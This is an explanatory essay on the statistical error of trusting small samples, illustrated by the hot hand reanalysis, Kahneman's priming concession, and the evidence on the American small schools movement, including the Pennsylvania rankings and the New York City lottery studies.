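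A person with wrong expectations about chance can come to believe in differences that don't exist, even without a special preference for causal explanations. The economist Rabin showed this with a mathematical model of someone who expects good and bad results to balance out quickly. Suppose that every fund manager succeeds in half of all years, purely by luck. The person thinks of each manager's results as balls drawn from an urn that holds two successes and two failures, and the balls are not put back. After one success, only one of the three remaining balls is a success, so the person expects one manager in six to have two good years in a row (1/2 × 1/3), when in fact one in four will. The person therefore sees more double successes and double failures than expected, and concludes that some managers are good and others bad.

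Rabin called this "fictitious variation". The same reasoning, applied to counties instead of managers, would lead people to see some counties as healthier than others even if the underlying risk were equal everywhere. The model shows that the mistake follows from the belief, but it doesn't show how often real people reason this way.

### Does training help?

Tversky and Kahneman doubted that research experience would correct the error, because researchers can explain away each surprise before they learn from it. They thought students might learn more by drawing repeated samples and watching the results vary, but weren't confident of that either.

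Bishop, Thompson and Parker (2022), in *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?*, tried something similar with 100 people who had studied life or social sciences. In each round of an online game, players saw data from two groups, starting with 10 data points per group and doubling up to 320. In half the rounds, the groups came from populations whose averages differed by 0.3 standard deviations; in the other half, they came from the same population. Players could answer at any time or wait for more data, and they earned money for correct answers.

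Players earned more in the last of the four blocks than in the first, and about 38 per cent said they had learned to wait for larger samples. But their scores on a separate six-question quiz about sample size did not improve. Before training, the two halves of the group averaged 1.7 and 1.96 correct answers. With four options per question, guessing would give an average of 1.5. On questions modelled on the hospital problem, the most common answer both before and after training was that size makes no difference.

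Some of the wrong answers don't fit a simple belief in small samples. In one pair of questions, participants often asked for more data when the sample was 10, which was too few, and just as often when it was 160, which was enough. They seem to have known that more data are better, but not how much is enough.

The study doesn't rule out a small benefit. The researchers calculated that their main test of whether the learning carried over had only about an even chance of detecting a one-question gain on the quiz among those who learned from the game. They suggested combining the game with explicit instruction. For the county maps, the practical lesson may be the one Tversky and Kahneman gave in 1971, to do the calculation rather than trust intuition.

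### Kahneman's own small samples

Kahneman himself later put too much trust in small samples. An early chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* describes experiments on priming, in which slight cues are supposed to change behaviour (for example, reading words associated with old age makes people walk more slowly). Many of these experiments were underpowered, meaning they had too few participants to detect a realistic effect reliably. Replication Index, a blog that estimates from published statistics how likely results are to replicate, gave the chapter a score of 19, the lowest in the book. A score below 50 implies that a result has less than an even chance of replicating.

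In a 2017 comment responding to the blog's criticism, Kahneman conceded that he had placed too much faith in underpowered studies. He had known that the samples were small, but so many laboratories reported the same kind of result that he thought the effects must be solid. He now saw that agreement as a warning. If each of ten studies has an even chance of success, all ten will succeed only about once in a thousand times, so an unbroken run of successes suggests that failures have gone unpublished or that researchers have adjusted their analyses until something worked. He also acknowledged the irony that his first paper with Tversky had been about this mistake. His concession concerned priming and does not affect the evidence from the hospital problem.

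### The hot hand

A different correction does affect the chapter on small numbers, where Kahneman used the "hot hand" in basketball as an example of people seeing patterns in chance. Players and fans believe that someone who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985 Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky looked for this effect in shooting records and found no good evidence of it. Psychologists then treated the belief as an illusion for decades.

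In 2018 the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed that the classic analysis itself contained a small-sample bias. Three flips of a fair coin are enough to demonstrate it. The first step is to calculate, for each possible sequence, what share of the flips right after a head are also heads.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 1 |
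| HHT | 2 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 |
| TTH | 0 | undefined |
| TTT | 0 | undefined |

The average share of heads after a head, over the six sequences where it exists, is (1 + 1/2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 6, or 5/12. Yet four of the eight flips that follow a head are heads, as expected from a fair coin. The average falls below 1/2 because it gives every sequence the same weight. HHH has two flips that follow a head, both heads, but counts no more than HTH, which has only one, a tail.

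The bias shrinks in longer sequences and grows when the analyst looks at longer streaks. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the share of heads after three heads in a row averages about 46 per cent, and after three tails about 54 per cent. A player with no hot hand who makes half of 100 shots should therefore appear to shoot about eight percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. In the controlled shooting test of 1985, college players shot about three points better after three hits. The original researchers treated this as no real difference, but compared with the eight-point deficit expected by chance, it is an advantage of roughly 11 points. Miller and Sanjurjo concluded that the data supported a hot hand. Fans may still exaggerate its strength, but the belief that it exists is no longer a good example of people seeing patterns in chance.

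## Did the same mistake produce the small schools movement?

The same mistake probably played only a small part in producing the small schools movement. From about 2000, American foundations and school districts spent heavily on replacing large high schools with small ones, and Wainer and Kahneman both presented this as the costly version of the county error. The error does distort school rankings, but the movement's best-known funder, the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, gave other reasons for its grants. Later studies also found that new small schools in New York City helped their students.

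### Small schools at both ends

Small schools are unusually common among the schools with the highest test scores. Like small counties, they should be overrepresented at both the top and the bottom of the ranking by chance, even if size has no effect on learning. Their number at the top is therefore not enough to show that they teach better.

Wainer and Harris Zwerling tested this on Pennsylvania's public schools. Of the 1,662 schools with fifth-grade scores (ages 10 to 11), six of the top 50 were among the smallest 3 per cent. If size and scores were unrelated, we would expect 1.5, and six or more would occur only about once in 300 tries. But nine of the bottom 50 were also among the smallest 3 per cent. The straight line that best fits scores against enrolment was nearly flat, so small schools did about as well on average as large ones.

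At eleventh grade, small schools were again overrepresented among both the highest and lowest scores, but this time larger schools did better on average. Wainer suggested that very small high schools can't offer as many courses or specialist teachers. He cited Mountlake Terrace High School in the Seattle area, which used a Gates grant of almost a million dollars to split its 1,800 students among five small schools. Students complained of having only one English teacher and one maths teacher, and of staff teaching subjects they didn't really know.

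Wainer thought the fifth-grade result was what de Moivre's equation predicts. The equation does predict the direction of the effect, but the effect looks too large for chance alone. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, separated lasting differences between North Carolina's elementary schools from one-off influences, such as an unusually able year group or a dog barking outside during the test. One-off influences made up 27 per cent of the variance in average maths scores among the smallest fifth of schools and 13 per cent among the largest fifth. If lasting differences vary equally in both groups, the small schools' averages should be only about a tenth more spread out than the large schools'.

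The smallest 3 per cent of Pennsylvania's schools are a more extreme group than a smallest fifth, but noise on this scale still seems unlikely to give them 15 places on the two lists instead of three. They probably also differ from larger schools in lasting ways. A small school may draw on a single neighbourhood, rich or poor, while a large one mixes several.

The Pennsylvania data also don't show what would happen if a district made its schools smaller, because they compare different schools, with different students, at one time. If small schools helped children but also enrolled poorer ones, the two effects could cancel out and leave a flat line. The upward slope at eleventh grade could come from large suburban schools with well-off families.

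Researchers who tried to allow for such differences reached conflicting answers. Barbara Schneider and colleagues accounted for family income, race and the courses students had taken. Education Week's *Smaller Not Necessarily Better, School-Size Study Concludes* (2006) reported their finding that small schools benefited only the students already most likely to attend them, who were mostly white and from rural or suburban areas. Kuziemko's *Using shocks to school enrollment to estimate the effect of school size* (2006) followed Indiana schools whose enrolment changed abruptly when other schools opened, closed or merged. This design is better for the question because it compares each school with itself. Maths scores and attendance rose where schools became smaller.

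### Awards that favour small schools

Chance matters much more when states judge schools by their students' progress. Every year from 1997, North Carolina honoured the 25 schools with the largest gains. Kane and Staiger found that 27.7 per cent of the smallest tenth of elementary schools were honoured at least once in four years, compared with 1.2 per cent of the largest tenth. Average maths gains did not differ significantly with school size, but the variance of gains was more than four times as large among the smallest schools.

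The state also sent assistance teams to schools with the poorest results. All but one of the elementary schools that received a team were in the smaller 40 per cent. Some of the very smallest schools avoided a team because the state required statistically significant evidence before sending one. A large school could therefore improve its chance of an award by splitting up, without teaching any better, though it would also be more likely to receive an assistance team.

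Yearly changes in a school's score are even noisier. A lucky year raises the score, and the return to normal lowers it again. The correlation between one year's change and the next would be −0.5 if scores were pure noise, and zero if every change were permanent and unrelated to the next. For fourth-grade maths in North Carolina it was −0.37, which implies that about 74 per cent of the variance in yearly changes was temporary.

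People still find causes for these changes. In 1999, Provincetown showed the greatest improvement in Massachusetts, and the *Boston Globe* ran a long story on Provincetown's new teaching strategies. Just 22 students had taken the test, a figure given only in the detailed table of results.

Small schools are at a disadvantage when the target is low enough for most schools to reach. California required a modest improvement from the whole school and from each sizeable ethnic or low-income group within it. Most schools were improving by more than the target, so extra noise was more likely to make a school miss an award than win one. Early versions of the No Child Left Behind Act, the federal school law of 2001, would have required improvement every year. Over 98 per cent of North Carolina's elementary schools would have failed to meet that requirement at least once in five years, although the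 share of the state's students who were proficient in maths rose from 55 to 70 per cent over the period.

Kane and Staiger suggested comparing schools with others of similar size, or setting thresholds near the middle of the range. Averaging several years also helps. Their best method, a form of shrinkage, gave more weight to past results where a single year was unreliable. It explained more than twice as much of the variation in schools' later performance as a single year's score did.

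### Why the Gates Foundation paid for small schools

Greenspun (2016), in *Gates Foundation statistical error repeated in the New York Times?*, gives the popular version, in which the foundation acted after finding that many of the best high schools were small. Kahneman wrote more specifically that the Pennsylvania figures had encouraged the foundation to invest. Those figures can't have prompted its first grants, because the foundation launched its programme in 2000 and Wainer and Zwerling, who were critics of the movement, published their analysis in 2006.

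Wainer's figure of about $1.7 billion by 2001 covers education projects of all kinds. In November 2001, Education Week (2001) put the amount for small schools at $277 million. By June 2004 that amount was about $647 million out of $2.2 billion in education grants, according to Education Week's *Major Gates Foundation Grants To Support Small High Schools* (2004). The small-schools total reached about $1 billion in late 2005 (Education Week, 2005), so Wainer's closing remark about "more than a billion dollars" was fair by the time he wrote it.

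The foundation's main argument was about relationships. Tom Vander Ark, then its education director, told Congress that high school students had little contact with adults (Vander Ark, 2001, *2001 House Appropriations Committee*). SRI's *High Time for High School Reform*, an early evaluation of the programme, described the programme's aim as replacing large, anonymous schools with small communities where adults know the students and the work is demanding. Officials often said size was a means to this end.

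Vander Ark also appealed to research, but that part of his case was weaker. Kathleen Cotton reviewed 23 studies of achievement in small schools; according to the teachers' union AFT, nine found an improvement and 14 found no effect. *Assessing the Effects of Small School Size on Mathematics Achievement* (2008) objected that much of the movement rested on correlations that did not adjust for which students attend small schools. That is a serious fault, but it differs from neglecting sample size because larger samples wouldn't fix it. It is closer to the problem with Florida's unadjusted cancer rates.

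One of Vander Ark's remarks comes close to the county error. Education Week (2000) quoted him as saying that the grants went to people committed to "a set of attributes that all successful schools share", one of which was a small, personal environment. Anyone who studies only successful schools will find many small ones, but would also find many among the failing schools. This kind of reasoning may well have made the research look more convincing than it was. It plays a minor part in public statements compared with the argument about relationships, but those statements can't show how much it mattered in private.

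Bill Gates (2009) was disappointed with the results. He wrote in his *2009 Annual Letter* that the foundation had made over $2 billion in grants for better high schools, but that many of its small schools had not raised achievement significantly. Many had better attendance and graduation rates than their peers, but most fell short in preparing students for college. New schools had done better than converted ones. Gates then praised a few outstanding schools, nearly all of them charter schools (publicly funded but independently run) with longer days. Picking out the best schools and asking what they have in common is again risky, although lottery studies have since supported some charter schools of this type.

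### What the New York lotteries found

The foundation stopped funding small schools in 2008, according to Chalkbeat's *Report again finds graduation rate gains at city’s small schools*. The strongest evidence came later from New York City, which opened more than 150 small high schools without entrance tests between 2002 and 2008.

Every eighth-grader in the city lists up to 12 high schools in order of preference, and a central computer assigns the places. Some schools give priority to certain applicants, such as those who live nearby or have attended an information session. If a school can't take everyone in a priority group, random numbers decide who gets in. The winners and losers of this lottery should be alike on average, so a later difference between them must come from the offer of a place.

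In *Small High Schools and Student Achievement* (2013), Abdulkadiroğlu, Hu and Pathak compared winners and losers of the lotteries at 108 of 151 small-school programmes. Some winners went elsewhere and some losers got into a small school by another route, so the economists scaled up the difference between the two groups. By the time of the state maths exam, for example, winners had spent 0.46 years longer in small schools than losers and scored about 0.06 standard deviations higher. Dividing the score difference by the difference in years, using unrounded figures, gives a gain of roughly 0.14 standard deviations for each year in a small school.

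MDRC, a non-profit research organization, ran a separate lottery study of about 16,000 students who entered high school between 2005 and 2008. MDRC's *Long-Term Findings Show New York City’s Small High Schools Boost Postsecondary Enrollment* (2026) reports their results up to six years after they were due to graduate. The table compares the two sets of results.

| Outcome | Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues | MDRC |
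|---|---|---|
| Finishing high school | up 9 percentage points | up nearly 10 points |
| Enrolling in college | up 7 points | up 9.5 points (straight after high school) |
| Four-year college degree | not studied | up 2.5 points |
| SAT (college entrance test) scores | no gain | not reported |
| Employment and earnings | not studied | no effect |

The gains are large for a school reform. In one of MDRC's earlier reports, 70.4 per cent of small-school students graduated in four years, compared with 60.9 per cent of similar students elsewhere. Small schools raised college enrolment much more than they raised degree completion. They had no effect on earnings, which is disappointing, though many of the students were still in education when the follow-up ended. The Gates Foundation paid for MDRC's study, but the economists used a different sample and method and found a similar effect on graduation.

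The original inference is still invalid. Small schools would appear at both ends of a ranking whether small size helped, harmed or did nothing, so their presence at the top is very weak evidence about the effect of size. The lottery studies avoid this problem because they compare averages over thousands of students instead of picking out extreme schools.

### Was it the size?

New York changed much more than the size of its schools. School organizers had to win approval for a detailed proposal, and many received start-up grants and help from outside organizations. Principals had more freedom than usual, including over hiring. Gordon Berlin, then MDRC's president, told Education Week (2014) that many other cities had changed little except school size.

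The students who got in through the lottery had about 160 other students in their ninth grade, compared with about 860 for similar students who lost, but their classes were no smaller. Adults at their schools were much more likely to know students by name, and there was less gang activity. But the small schools offered fewer courses and had less experienced teachers and higher staff turnover.

*Are Small High Schools the Magic Bullet* (2014), a post on the blog of the education historian Diane Ravitch, argued that the comparison was unfair because the new schools had more money and space and, in their early years, excluded students with special needs and those still learning English. The exclusion can't explain the gap by making winners abler than losers, since neither group in the economists' sample included such students, but the results may not apply to them. Winners also had classmates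 with better earlier scores, which may have helped. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found that the two groups' schools spent similar amounts per student, but their figures left out support donated by outside organizations.

Another reason to doubt the exam results is that some New York schools seem to have raised marks that fell just short of a pass. When the economists left out 12 small schools that the city had audited for suspicious results, the gain in maths remained, the gain in English was no longer statistically significant, and the gain in graduation rates was slightly larger.

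The lotteries also cover only schools with more applicants than places. Popular schools may be better than the rest, so the average new small school could have done worse than these did. MDRC compared the small schools with the city's other high schools at the time, not with the failing ones they replaced.

The economists tried to estimate the effect of size itself. If the whole benefit came from size, 100 fewer students in ninth grade would raise maths scores by 0.024 standard deviations and college attendance by about one percentage point. If better leadership or carefully chosen staff also helped, the true effect of size is smaller. Closer attention from adults is harder to classify, because it may result from having fewer students. Even if size accounts for the whole benefit, a district that made its high schools slightly smaller would see almost no improvement. New York's results came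 from schools about a fifth as large as the alternatives.
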